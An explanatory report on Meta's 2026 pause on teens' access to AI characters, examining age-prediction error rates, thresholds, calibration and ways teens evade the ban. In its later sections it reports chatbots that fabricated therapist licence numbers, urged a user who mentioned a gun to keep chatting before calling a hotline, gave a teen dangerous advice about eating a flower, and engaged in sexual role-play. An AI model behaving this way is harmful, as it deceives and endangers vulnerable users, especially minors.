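The same age estimate can justify different actions because the consequences of an error depend on what the service decides to do with the estimate. In *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 85 publications on children's age assurance and argue for separating a claim about someone's age from the decision that a service bases on it. A 30% chance that a user is a teen might be enough to block one feature but not to restrict her whole account.

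### Asking instead of guessing

The rule assumes that the service must either block an account or leave it alone. The service could also ask the user for better evidence, such as a selfie or an identity document. Ofcom reported that all four social media services in its sample that relied on age prediction might do this when unsure of a user's age.

Suppose that asking counts as a harm of 0.2 on the same scale, for the trouble and loss of privacy, and that the check is always right. Asking then does less expected harm than leaving the account alone when 9*p* is more than 0.2, and less than blocking it when 1 − *p* is more than 0.2. The service should therefore ask everyone whose probability of being a teen is between about 2% and 80%. In the example, asking these 38,500 people reduces the total harm from 63,500 to 45,700.

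This works best if the mistakes are concentrated among the uncertain scores, and there is some evidence that they are. In *A-GE* (2026), a study of age checks based on fine-grained motion, the scores for wrong decisions were on average about 0.05 from the dividing line. Scores for correct decisions were on average 0.23 from it when the minimum age was 14, and 0.14 when it was 21. But motion data is very different from Instagram activity, and a teacher whose whole account looks like a teenager's could score far from the line and still be misjudged.

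### A 17-year-old a month from turning 18

Suppose a girl who turns 18 next month has an Instagram account with a birthday that would make her 20. The software estimates a 60% probability that she is a teen. With a threshold of 10%, the service blocks her, and the decision counts as correct because she is a teen.

It is less clear that restricting her was worthwhile. In a month she will be allowed to use the characters anyway, so missing her does at most a month's harm. If that harm is half as bad as wrongly restricting an adult, the threshold for restricting someone like her is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or 67%, and the service should not restrict her. The ninefold figure is an average over all teens and overstates the harm of missing her.

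But the service doesn't know she is nearly 18. Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) concluded in *Age Assurance Online* that facial age estimation cannot reliably tell whether someone is just above or just below an age threshold. Her activity is unlikely to be a better guide, since her friends and habits will be much the same the day after her birthday. If the software gives everyone within a few months of 18 about a 50% chance of being under 18, a 10% threshold blocks all of them, including those who are already adults.

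A better rule would weigh the harm of an error separately for each age. Suppose two accounts each have a 20% chance of being a teen's. The first belongs to either a 13-year-old or her mother, and the second to someone who is either 17 or 19. Suppose also that restricting an adult does 1 unit of harm, missing a 13-year-old does 20, and missing a 17-year-old does 2. Leaving the first account alone has an expected harm of 4, against 0.8 for blocking it, so the service should block it. For the second account the figures are 0.4 and 0.8, so the service should leave it alone. A model that only sorts people into teens and adults, like the classifier Meta described in 2022, cannot make this distinction. The service would need a probability for each age.

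The pause covers every teen, with no exception for those who are nearly 18, and treating a missed 17-year-old as a less serious error than a missed 13-year-old wouldn't change that. The service would still block a 17-year-old whose real birthday it knew, and would only need to be surer before overriding a claimed adult birthday. New York's rules on age checks take a similar approach, tolerating more misses at 17 than at 13, according to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark*.

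Correctly blocking her today can still lead to an error, because she turns 18 within weeks. If the service has no reliable way of noticing when she does, it will then be wrongly restricting an adult. The simple rule assumes that a correct block does no harm, so it leaves out this later harm, some of which should count in today's decision.

### When a score of 0.1 does not mean 10%

The cost rule requires calibrated scores. A model is calibrated if about 10% of the accounts it scores at 0.1 belong to teens, and likewise for every other score. A model can be good at ranking accounts from least to most likely to be a teen's and still be poorly calibrated.

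False birthdays in the training data are one cause, because they lower the scores. If 40% of teens carry an adult label, and those teens are otherwise like the rest, a threshold of 0.1 catches only accounts whose true probability of belonging to a teen is above 17%. A threshold meant to treat a missed teen as nine times as bad as a restricted adult then treats her as only five times as bad.

Training on equal numbers of teens and adults has the opposite effect. The model then scores users as if half of those who claim to be adults were teens. If the real base rate is 5%, a score of 0.5 means a 5% probability that the user is a teen, and a 10% probability corresponds to a score of about 0.68. A service that used a threshold of 0.1 without adjusting for the base rate would block very large numbers of adults.

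Estimates in years need calibrating as well. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026) describes software that estimates age from the back of a hand and converts the estimate into a probability of being an adult, using a bell curve centered on the estimated age. If the curve's standard deviation is six years, a person with an estimated age of 25.7 has a 10% chance of being under 18. But if the software's errors have a standard deviation of eight years, that chance is about 17%. The researchers set their threshold by comparing the shares of minors and adults it let in. That method can work even with badly calibrated scores, as long as the people in the test resemble the service's users.

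Scores can also go out of date. Suppose Meta's model was perfectly calibrated when 5% of users claiming to be adults were teens, and the pause then led enough teens to open accounts with adult birthdays to raise that share to 10%. If the new teens behaved like the ones already there, an account that the model scored at 5% would now have a 10% chance of being a teen's. To keep treating a missed teen as nine times as bad as a wrongly restricted adult, Meta would have to lower its threshold from 0.1 to about 0.05. It could only know this by checking the true ages of a new sample of users.

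## Measured accuracy of age prediction

Meta could measure the accuracy of its age prediction by asking a few thousand randomly chosen users to prove their ages. It may have done so, but it does not appear to have published a miss rate or a false alarm rate, so most of the useful evidence comes from other companies' systems and from tests of other methods.

### What Meta has published

eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) reports that Meta announced its new checks in May 2026 without giving error rates in either direction, results by demographic group, or figures for users close to 13, 16 or 18. It adds that Meta had not clearly explained whether a person reviews a flagged account before Meta restricts it.

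Meta does not appear to have filled any of these gaps since. New Mexico's lawsuit brought many of Meta's internal documents into evidence, but the findings of fact in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) include no error rate for the age model.

The closest thing to an accuracy result is in Meta's May post. Meta wrote that in its own tests, AI review of accounts that users had reported as belonging to a child under 13 was more accurate than human review alone, but it gave no numbers. Judging reported accounts is also a different task from searching every account, since the person who reported the account may know the child.

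Meta publishes counts, which don't measure accuracy. It wrote in May that it had placed "millions of accounts" with adult birthdays into Teen Accounts in the first four countries. Suppose the number was 4 million. If 5 million teens had claimed to be adults and 3.8 million of the moved accounts were theirs, Meta missed 24% of the teens, and 95% of the people it moved were teens. If 8 million teens had claimed to be adults and only 2 million of the moved accounts were theirs, Meta missed 75% of the teens, and half of the people it moved were adults. The announcement would be true in both cases. Meta could also raise the count by lowering its threshold for classifying a user as a teen, even if every extra account belonged to an adult.

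A larger total in the same post, "hundreds of millions of teens" enrolled in Teen Accounts since 2024, is even less informative about accuracy because it includes everyone who gave a teen birthday. Enrolling them requires no prediction.

### ChatGPT and YouTube

OpenAI announced age prediction for ChatGPT three days before Meta announced the pause, and its system works much like Meta's. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the software estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. Users who state an age under 18 get extra safeguards without any prediction.

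OpenAI's age-prediction software has what appears to be the only public miss rate for a large system of this kind. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the software had mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI was planning to let adults generate erotic content, and some staff worried that minors would get access. The Decoder applied the 12% rate to about 100 million weekly users under 18, which would mean 12 million missed minors. Fewer should actually lose their protections, because OpenAI protects minors who gave their real age, whatever the software predicts.

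It is unclear which minors OpenAI counted, which matters a great deal for any comparison with Meta. If it tested only minors who had claimed to be adults, the 12% is the kind of rate that matters for the pause. If it tested all minors and counted those who had given their real age as successes, the software did far worse. With 18% of minors claiming to be adults, an overall miss rate of 12% would mean it missed 12 of every 18 of them, or 67%. OpenAI may also have run the software on all minors and ignored their stated ages. The 12% would then be an average, and the miss rate for minors who pose as adults would probably be higher because they are harder to spot than the rest.

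OpenAI does not appear to have published a false alarm rate to go with the 12%, but its software has flagged some adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were put in teen mode during the worldwide rollout and worried about what getting out would mean for their privacy. Complaints like these can't be turned into a rate, because adults who never notice the restriction don't complain and some people who do complain may be minors. A better source would be the number of flagged users who later prove they are 18 or over. That number would be a minimum for wrongly restricted adults, since others will give up or refuse to hand over a document.

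Like Meta, OpenAI updates its predictions. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that a new prediction can move an account into the teen version even if its owner has used the adult one before. The share of minors missed throughout a year should therefore be lower than the share missed on any one day. The share of adults flagged at least once during the year should be higher than the share flagged on any one day.

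In 2025, Google began using a comparable AI system on YouTube to separate adults from minors by their viewing histories (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement bets on AI*). Google does not appear to have published an error rate for it either. Parents often play videos for their children on their own accounts, so software that relies only on viewing history may mistake a parent who plays cartoons every afternoon for a child.

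### What the Australian trial examined

Australia's government funded a trial of age assurance before its restrictions on under-16s took effect. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. Nine providers took part in the portion on age inference, the trial's term for working out an age band from records or behaviour rather than from a face or a date of birth.

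The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* (2025) gives as its main finding that age inference is "viable and effective", but its reviewers did not try out the systems or check their accuracy with real or synthetic data. They worked from the vendors' own practice statements and privacy policies, interviews and public information, and one of their criteria was "Accuracy (as claimed)". The executive summary nevertheless credits several participants with having "demonstrated high accuracy in real-world use cases", which can only mean that the vendors reported high accuracy.

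The review is more useful as a ranking of evidence. The reviewers considered enrolment to vote a strong sign of adulthood because Australian law sets a minimum age for it. They treated app preferences and general browsing with caution. They rated content engagement and account activity as weak evidence, which vendors typically used in combination or for early screening. The Age Check Certification Scheme also cites documentation that excluded social media followers as too unreliable. Meta relies heavily on the kinds of evidence the reviewers rated lowest, but it has far more of this evidence for each user than a vendor who sees a single session. The trial can't show how much that helps.

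The reviewers treat owning a credit card as strong evidence that a person is an adult, but they also note that Australians can hold a card at 16 as an additional user on someone else's account. A service that accepted cards as proof of being 18 would mistake 16-year-olds with these cards for adults.

### Why a selfie test measures something else

Researchers have tested facial age estimation much more thoroughly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, evaluated several algorithms in 2024. According to eWeek, NIST found that the technology had improved, that no algorithm was clearly the best, and that performance varied with image quality and the person's age, sex and country of birth.

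These face scan results can't be used to estimate how often prediction from activity errs, because the two methods fail on different people. A face scanner may mistake a 16-year-old who looks 20 for an adult, but her friends and posts could still reveal that she is a teenager. Meta's software may classify a 23-year-old teacher as a teenager because she follows revision pages, but she may then easily pass a face scan.

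At a later step, a user who tries to change a birthday from under 18 to over 18 must show Meta an identity document or take a selfie for a facial age estimate by Yoti, an outside company. The accuracy of that estimate helps determine how many teens pass the check and how many adults fail it.

*Meta has ability to verify users' age, reduce CSAM* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Brian Levine, an expert witness in the New Mexico case, cited a claim by the company Yoti that its selfie software is 99% accurate at recognising children aged 6 to 12 as under 13. This average can hide a higher error rate among 12-year-olds, because hardly any 6-year-old looks 13. If the test included equal numbers at each age and all the errors were among the 12-year-olds, the software would have classed about 7% of them as 13 or older. The figure also leaves out the opposite error, such as classing a 14-year-old as 12.

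Roblox, a gaming company, requires a video selfie from users who want to chat. Its chief safety officer said in 2025 that the system can estimate the ages of people between about 5 and 25 to within one or two years, though Ortutay noted that some users have reported inaccuracies. An error of one or two years would not affect whether a 9-year-old is classified as under 18, but it could change the result for anyone from 16 to 20.

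### Accuracy near the age of 18

A rough calculation shows how much the risk of misclassification depends on how close a person is to 18. *Australia's Age Assurance Trial Finds Tech Viable*, a news summary from Particle News, reports that face-scanning tools in the Australian trial were accurate to within 18 months in 85% of cases. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on the true age, their standard deviation is about 12.5 months. The table gives the share of people whom such a tool would put on the wrong side of 18, assuming birthdays are spread evenly through each year.

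| True age | Estimated on the wrong side of 18 |
|---|---|
| 13 to 15 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 32% |
| 18 | 32% |
| 19 | 8% |
| 20 to 22 | 0.4% |

The tool misses about 8% of 13-to-17-year-olds on average, and almost all the missed teens are 16 or 17. A tester who recruited only 13-year-olds and 30-year-olds would report close to 100% accuracy for the same tool. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless the tester also reports the ages of the people in the sample.

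Nobody appears to have published a similar table for predicting age from activity. The pattern is probably the same, with a wider band of uncertainty, because many people's friends and habits change little between 16 and 20. Verifymy, a vendor in the Australian trial, had this problem when it inferred age from the type of email address a person used, registration details and login patterns. The method identified school-aged users particularly well, but results for people aged 16 to 19 often clustered near the boundary.

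The services that used Verifymy typically discarded borderline results and asked for a facial age estimate instead. This is sensible, but a vendor that leaves out the cases it declined to judge will report higher accuracy than one that has to classify everybody. Meta has to allow or refuse access to the characters for every user, including those aged 17 and 18.

### Quiet accounts, shared accounts and demographic groups

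Accuracy probably also depends on how active a person is on the service. The Australian reviewers thought it would be hard to infer the age groups of children and young people, because few of them have a large enough digital footprint. In 2022, Meta described a separate check for people new to the platform, but it has not published the results.

An overall miss rate can hide large differences between groups of teens. Suppose that 80% of the teens who claim to be adults are active and the software misses 5% of them, while the other 20% post almost nothing and it misses 40%. The overall miss rate is then 12%, the same as the figure reported for ChatGPT. But a teenager who has just opened a second account to get the AI characters back has little activity on it, so the miss rate would be closer to 40%.

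Shared accounts make it unclear what counts as a correct prediction. Australia's online safety regulator found that 54% of the 8-to-12-year-olds who used social media did so through a parent's or carer's account, eWeek reported. Those children are younger than the users the pause covers, but a 14-year-old may also borrow her mother's account. If the software flags that account as a teen's, a tester will record a wrongly restricted adult if the test uses the owner's age, but may record a correct prediction if it uses the age of whoever was on the account that day.

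Differences between demographic groups are better documented for faces than for behaviour. In addition to NIST's findings on sex and country of birth, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* reports that face-scanning tools were becoming more consistent across groups, but that Indigenous people remained underrepresented. The reviewers also warned that some age inference systems risked bias because, for example, recent migrants and people in remote First Nations communities may be missing from the records that vendors rely on.

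Software that predicts age from activity could also easily be less accurate for some groups than for others. Meta (2022) was testing models that used writing style to judge whether a user was an adult or a teen, but adults writing in a second language may use short, simple sentences, and slang spreads at different speeds in different places. Meta has published no results by group. An overall false alarm rate of 1% could mean 0.5% for nine-tenths of adults and 5.5% for the rest, who would then be eleven times as likely to lose access to a product by mistake.

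### Users with a reason to deceive

Most tests involve people who have nothing to gain from a wrong answer, so they don't try tricks such as having an older sibling take their place in a selfie. In the Australian review of age inference, the reviewers did not try to defeat the systems. Seven of the nine providers described some protection against faked evidence, but the reviewers did not test whether it worked.

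Tests based on real accounts have the same problem. A sample drawn from people who post about their birthdays contains too few teenagers who hide their age, so software can score very well on the sample and still miss most of those teenagers.

The 12% figure for ChatGPT may be closer to real conditions, but the Journal reported it while OpenAI was still planning its adult mode, so minors had less reason to pose as adults than they would after its launch. Likewise, any rate Meta measured before January 2026 comes from a time when teens could still use the AI characters.

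Few 15-year-olds would spend months imitating an adult's activity, for example by following mortgage advisers and staying offline after school, just to make age-prediction software classify them as older. But they can easily open a second account and use it only to talk to the characters, which makes the software's accuracy on their main accounts irrelevant.

### The plausible range

Meta's count of "millions" puts a rough ceiling on false alarms, although it is not an accuracy rate. According to internal Meta data that an expert witness presented in the New Mexico trial, Instagram had 1,030,640 monthly users aged 18 or over in the state in March 2024. About one American in 160 lives in New Mexico, so if Instagram is equally popular elsewhere, it has about 165 million adult users in the United States.

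"Millions" normally means fewer than 10 million, so even if every account that Meta moved in the first four countries had belonged to an American adult, the false alarm rate in the United States would have been at most about 6%. If at least half of the accounts belonged to teens, the rate would have been at most about 3%. These limits would be higher if Meta ran its software on only some American accounts during the test phase, and they would not apply to the pause if Meta uses a lower threshold to enforce it.

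The false alarm rate is unlikely to be close to zero unless Meta uses a very cautious threshold. Suppose 18- and 19-year-olds each make up 2% of adult users. A tool as accurate as the face scanners in the table would wrongly flag 0.8% of all adults from those two ages alone, and any mistakes about teachers or parents would add to that. A false alarm rate between about 0.5% and 3% therefore seems plausible.

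The count doesn't show how many teens Meta missed. The same internal data listed 195,453 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico. If that figure covers only users who gave teen birthdays, and 18% of teens give adult birthdays, as Ofcom's British survey suggests, another 43,000 teens in the state were claiming to be adults. That scales up to about 7 million nationwide. Meta might have moved 2 million accounts or 9 million, so it could have missed most of these teens or very few.

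The evidence is consistent with a miss rate of about 10% to 65% among teens who claim to be adults. The low end is close to the 12% reported for ChatGPT and the 8% average from the selfie calculation. The ChatGPT figure would rise to roughly the high end if OpenAI counted minors who had given their real age as successes. The miss rate is more likely to be near the low end for teens with long-established, busy accounts and near the high end for those who open a new account to get around the block.

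In New Mexico, these ranges would mean between 4,000 and 28,000 missed teens and between 5,000 and 30,000 wrongly restricted adults, so it is impossible to tell which error Meta makes more often. There is also no public evidence that its software is better or worse than OpenAI's, works equally well in India and Canada, or has improved since 2022.

The outside audits that Meta accepted in its August 2026 settlement with state attorneys general may produce better figures. The numerical goals that Ortutay described concern minors whom Meta identifies as over 18, so the audits may reveal more about teens whom Meta misses than about adults who lose access by mistake.

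## Blocking one feature rather than a whole account

Mistaking an adult for a teen does her little harm if she loses only a set of chatbots, but much more if Meta also changes who can message her. As Meta announced it, the pause is a feature-level ban, which closes one part of a service to a group of users and leaves the rest of their accounts alone. Companies also restrict young users more broadly.

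| Restriction | Example | What a wrongly flagged adult loses |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-level ban | The pause | The AI characters |
| Account-level restriction | Teen Accounts | Open messaging, unfiltered content and overnight notifications |
| Product-wide ban | Character.AI's bar on open-ended chat | The main thing the service offers |
| Removal from the platform | Meta's deletion of under-13s' accounts on Instagram and Facebook | The whole account, unless she proves her age |

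Meta and Character.AI both stopped teenagers from talking to chatbots with personas. Character.AI announced its ban in October 2025 (Fortune, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, 2025). These chatbots are a small part of Instagram but most of what Character.AI offers, so an adult wrongly flagged as a teenager loses more of the service on Character.AI. She may still mind being placed in an Instagram Teen Account more, because her friends and relatives use Instagram to reach her.

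Engadget's *Meta will let kids under 13 use WhatsApp with parent-managed accounts* describes accounts on which a parent vets requests for the child. Meta's policy is still to remove children under 13 from Instagram and Facebook.

### The case for a lower threshold

Under the cost rule, a service should act on weaker evidence when wrongly restricting an adult does less harm. Suppose losing the characters does 1 unit of harm to an adult, and keeping them does 9 units of harm to a teen. The service should then block the characters for anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a teen. Suppose also that applying the other Teen Account settings does 5 units of harm to an adult, and leaving them off does 5 units of harm to a teen. The threshold for those settings is then 50%, so for a user with a 30% chance of being a teen, the service should block the characters but leave the other settings off.

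This argument depends on the harm to teens as well as the loss to adults. Teen Account settings also protect teens from risks other than chatbots, such as messages from strangers. If a teen without the settings suffered 95 units of harm rather than 5, the threshold for applying them would fall to 5%, below the threshold for blocking the characters, even if the loss to adults stayed the same. A lower threshold for the characters makes sense only if the characters account for a larger share of the harm to missed teens than of the loss to wrongly restricted adults.

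Regardless of these numbers, a feature-level ban also lets the service wait until someone tries to open a character before asking for a selfie or an identity document. Adults who have no interest in the characters would never see the request.

### When one label controls both

The service can use a lower threshold for blocking the characters only if it can block them without changing the rest of the account. If its software uses a single label, "teen" or "adult", to decide both the character block and the account-wide restrictions, the service has to use one threshold for both.

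In the earlier example of a million adult claimants, 40,000 accounts each had a 95% chance of belonging to a teen, 13,500 had a 44% chance, and the rest had less than a 10% chance. The table applies the costs above to those accounts.

| Policy | Adults who lose only the characters | Adults in Teen Accounts | Teens who keep the characters | Teens outside Teen Accounts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
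| Separate thresholds, 10% and 50% | 7,500 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 133,500 |
| One label, 50% threshold | 0 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 180,000 |
| One label, 30% threshold | 0 | 9,500 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 141,000 |

A service that had a 50% threshold for Teen Accounts and attached the character ban to it would get the results in the second row. Twice as many teens would keep the characters as under separate thresholds. The service could do better by recalculating the threshold for the combined restrictions. Wrongly restricting an adult would then do 6 units of harm and missing a teen would do 14, which gives a threshold of 6 ÷ 20, or 30%.

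The recalculated threshold brings the total harm close to that of separate thresholds, but the harm falls on different people. It places another 7,500 adults in Teen Accounts, when a separate threshold would have removed only their access to AI characters. An adult flagged because of concern about chatbots would also lose open messaging.

One label does have practical advantages. Teen Accounts already come with a prompt and a promised way to correct mistakes. A separate character ban would need its own notice and appeal, and without the notice some adults would never learn why the characters were missing. Support staff would also have to explain why Meta treats the same person as an adult in messages and as a teenager in chatbot conversations.

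### What Meta has said about the label

Meta has not said whether it uses one label or two. The January announcement refers only to "our age prediction technology" and gives no threshold for blocking the characters.

The available evidence suggests that Meta uses one age label for both AI characters and Teen Accounts. In an October 2025 post, Mosseri and Wang described the limits on AI characters as an addition to the protections in Teen Accounts, and wrote that Meta used AI to place suspected teens "into these protections". They did not mention a separate test for the characters. Meta's help page also lists the character ban as one of the restrictions "for Teen Accounts". Neither the post nor the help page describes users who lose the characters but otherwise keep an adult account.

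The main evidence for two labels is that the pause applied worldwide from the start, while the Teen Account system did not. However, uneven enforcement is a more likely explanation.

If Meta uses one label, it probably chose the threshold with Teen Accounts in mind, because it began testing that system nine months before the pause. Meta has not announced a change to the threshold since then. With one label, an adult who loses the characters by mistake would usually lose the other adult settings too, so the argument that adults lose little from the pause would not apply to her.

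### Where people can reach the characters

Meta said that the pause would apply "across our apps", but the apps hold different information about a user's age.

| Place | How people reach characters | Age information |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | The "AI chats" option in a new message, or some creators' profiles | Stated birthday and a long record of activity |
| Facebook and Messenger | Chats with characters | Stated birthday and activity on Facebook |
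| WhatsApp | Chats with characters | A phone number, and possibly no birthday |
| The web | The AI Studio site | The birthday on the account used to log in |

Instagram also has AI versions of creators, which Meta says can answer direct messages and story replies. A teenager could therefore write to a creator she follows and get an answer from a chatbot she never looked for. Meta labels the replies and lets creators choose whom their AI answers. At launch, Meta described these AIs separately from characters, so it is unclear whether the pause covers them. Meta's help page suggests that it does, because it says Meta removed "new chats with AIs" for users under 18.

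The phrase "new chats" leaves unclear whether teens can continue old ones. A teenager who already had a conversation open with a character would not need an entry point to AI Studio. Meta also wrote on the page that teens "can only chat with Meta AI", which implies that it closed existing conversations, but it did not say what happens to them.

In November 2026 Meta launched a separate Instagram app for messaging friends and family, one-on-one or in groups (Meta, *Introducing Direct*, 2026). It is unclear whether AI characters appear there too.

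#### WhatsApp

WhatsApp is the hardest app to fit into the pause. People could already talk to characters there before 2026. In an early announcement of its AI features, WhatsApp said some users could get the views of "dozens of characters" that Meta had made. Android Authority's *Forget your friends, Meta is bringing AI character creation to WhatsApp* (2025) reported that eligible users could text custom chatbots, and that a test version of the app showed signs of a tool for making them inside WhatsApp.

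People sign up for WhatsApp with a phone number. PhoneArena reported that a test version contained code requiring users to enter their birth year to keep using the app, with no way to change it later. The prompt was not public at the time, and it is unclear whether WhatsApp ever introduced it. ConductAtlas' *WhatsApp · WhatsApp Privacy Policy*, a summary of the company's terms, notes a minimum age of 13 but finds no description of how WhatsApp enforces it.

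Age prediction also has less data to draw on in WhatsApp. The app encrypts messages between people, so Meta cannot look there for the birthday greetings and mentions of tenth grade that can reveal a teenager's age on Instagram. Meta's systems do have to process chats with an AI character to produce a reply. A 15-year-old might mention her chemistry exam in one of these chats, but Meta does not appear to have said that it uses such remarks to estimate age on WhatsApp.

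WhatsApp may also lack a suitable label for teens. Engadget lists Teen Accounts on Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, and the new parent-managed WhatsApp accounts are for children under 13. Meta's help page likewise covers parents who supervise teens on Instagram and Messenger. If the pause depends on the Teen Account label, Meta would need to copy the label from another app, which it could do only for people whose accounts it can connect.

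Meta could solve the problem by asking for proof of age from every WhatsApp user who opens a character, or by removing characters from WhatsApp, but it has announced neither step. The pause is therefore probably weakest on WhatsApp, though this is an inference from what Meta knows about its users, not a test result.

### How a ban leaks

Even if the software classified every existing account correctly, some teenagers would still reach the characters, most easily by opening a second account with an adult birthday. A ban on one feature is especially vulnerable to this because a teenager can keep her friends and photos on her main account and use the new one only for chatbots. A second account works poorly for escaping Teen Account settings, since she would have to persuade her friends to follow her there.

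Second accounts could matter as much as the software's original errors. Suppose 1,000 teens used the characters before the pause and 180 of them had listed adult birthdays. If the software misses 30% of those 180, 54 teens keep access. If one in ten of the other 946 opens a second account, and the software misses 60% of these nearly empty accounts, another 57 regain access. Lowering the threshold would stop few of these accounts unless Meta were willing to block most new accounts.

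Meta made second accounts somewhat less useful in August 2026, when it stopped letting users create new characters. A teenager can still find a public character from a new account, but she can't rebuild a private one she made on her old account.

Borrowed accounts are harder to deal with. If a 14-year-old talks to a character on her mother's phone, the account and most of its activity are her mother's. Software sensitive enough to detect the daughter would also block the mother from using the characters. Asking for a selfie each time someone opens a character would work better, but few adults would accept that.

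Blocked teenagers can also turn to other companies' chatbots, such as ChatGPT. This is substitution rather than leakage, since Meta has still enforced its ban correctly, but the teenagers may or may not be safer there. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) covers reports that Meta contractors used fake teen accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. Such tests can help compare the alternatives, but they can't show how many teenagers moved to them after the pause. Character.AI's own ban should make the closest substitute harder to reach if its age checks work.

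The nearest substitute for the characters is Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's own apps. A teenager can ask it to answer as a pirate captain or a sympathetic older friend, and parents can't remove that option. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's planned controls would let parents turn off the characters but not the assistant.

The assistant's limits on romantic and sexual conversation should make role-play with it safer than role-play with a character that treats the teenager as an adult, but these protections have been unreliable in the past. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Meta AI with teen accounts and found that it repeatedly gave dangerous advice. When a tester wrote that a flower looked delicious and asked whether to eat it, the assistant agreed. The tests predate the pause, and Meta has since added protections.

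Parents would also struggle to notice role-play from the topic list Meta gives them. Meta files "interactions with AI" under Relationships, along with friendships and family, and shows all the sub-topics whenever any one of them comes up. A parent would see the same entry whether the teenager had spent the week talking to an imaginary boyfriend or had asked how to cheer up a friend.

### Tests since January 2026

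No journalist or researcher appears to have published a test of whether suspected teens who gave adult birthdays lost access to the AI characters after January 2026. 404 Media's 2025 test used accounts with minors' birthdays, and Common Sense Media also used teen accounts, so neither can show what happens to a teenager whom Meta has to identify by prediction.

Such a test would be difficult to run with fake accounts. If a reporter opened a new account with an adult birthday and reached a character, that would show only that the software can't recognise a teenager from an empty account. A better test would be to recruit, with parental consent, teenagers whose everyday accounts already list adult birthdays, and record what each could open on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp.

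The same test could show whether Meta uses one label for both restrictions. The researchers would need to record whether each account had Teen Account settings as well as whether it could open a character. If some accounts had lost the characters but kept all their adult settings, Meta would almost certainly be using a separate label or threshold. If the two restrictions always appeared together, Meta would probably be using one label.

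### A 16-year-old with two accounts

Suppose a 16-year-old joined Instagram at 10 and said she was 13, so her account now gives her age as 19. She follows her classmates but rarely posts, and the software estimates a 25% chance that she is under 18.

With separate thresholds of 10% for blocking the characters and 50% for changing the account, she loses the characters but keeps her adult account. With one label and a threshold of 30% or 50%, she keeps both. Her case therefore favours a separate threshold, because the evidence that she is a teen is strong enough to justify blocking one feature but too weak to justify changing her whole account.

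Her father could correct the birthday on her account, and the pause would then apply automatically, without any age prediction. In an article on Meta's Family Center site, the psychologist Ann-Louise Lockhart urges families to use teenagers' real ages, and the article comes with steps for checking or updating a date of birth. But her father can't correct an account he doesn't know about, and she now opens a second one with a birthday in 2001.

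The second account has no posts or friends, and she uses it only to talk to characters, which is itself a clue to her age. Suppose that 20% of new accounts used this way belong to teens and the rest to adults who want to keep their chatbot conversations private. At a 10% threshold, the service would block characters on all of these accounts, affecting four adults for every teen. By the figures used above, blocking is still worthwhile, because the four adults lose 4 units in total and the teen would have suffered 9. Moving all five people into Teen Accounts would not be worthwhile, because the adults would lose 24 units to spare the teen 14.

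Asking for a selfie would be better still. At 0.2 units per request, asking all five people would total 1 unit, not counting the selfie tool's mistakes. A tool as accurate as the one in the earlier calculation would pass about 8% of 16-year-olds as adults, so she would probably fail.

However, she may not need the second account if she can still reach the characters on WhatsApp. Unless Meta can link her WhatsApp number to her Instagram account, it may have no birthday or Teen Account label to act on.

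## What a missed teenager costs

The 16-year-old with a second account can open the same AI characters as any adult. The harm this does her is C_teen in the cost rule, so it helps determine how many adults Meta should be willing to restrict by mistake. Most of the examples so far set C_teen at nine times the harm of wrongly restricting an adult, but that number was invented. There is little evidence for a realistic number, and most of it comes from people who tested the chatbots, not from studies of teenagers.

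### What an adult birthday unlocks

Meta's chatbots are supposed to answer teens differently from adults. Mosseri and Wang explained in October 2025 that Meta wanted its AIs to avoid giving teens responses that would feel out of place in a movie rated for ages 13 and over. A teen mistaken for an adult gets the adult answers. She can also talk to any public character, and the parental controls do not apply to her account.

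*Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) gives the fullest description of the adult version. In April 2025, Meta still offered adults "romantic role-play" with both Meta AI and user-made characters. The Journal tested user-made characters that Meta recommended as popular and found that the vast majority would take part in sexual scenarios with adults.

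Some characters were risky for other reasons. Days later, 404 Media reported that therapy characters on Instagram made up licence numbers. When its reporter told conspiracy-themed characters "I have a gun", they gave a suicide hotline number but urged the reporter to keep talking to them before calling it. Meta has changed its models since then, so the adult characters of December 2026 may behave better or worse.

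A missed teen also gets the adult version of the Meta AI assistant, and her parents will not receive Meta's alerts about suicide and self-harm. However, Meta is building a way to contact first responders when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that someone is at imminent risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026). That help does not seem to depend on the user's age, so a missed teen might still get it.

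### What the pause changes for her

Meta restricted teens' access to the characters several times before the pause. Employees told The Wall Street Journal that Mark Zuckerberg approved a plan in late 2024 to bar registered teen accounts from user-made chatbots. The Decoder (2025) reported that in August 2025 Meta blocked minors from characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl" and limited them to chatbots for education and creativity. The limited group of characters that Mosseri and Wang described followed in October.

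Each step applied only to users Meta thought were teens. A 15-year-old whom Meta thought was an adult could use the adult characters in December 2025 and still could in March 2026, so the pause did nothing for her directly.

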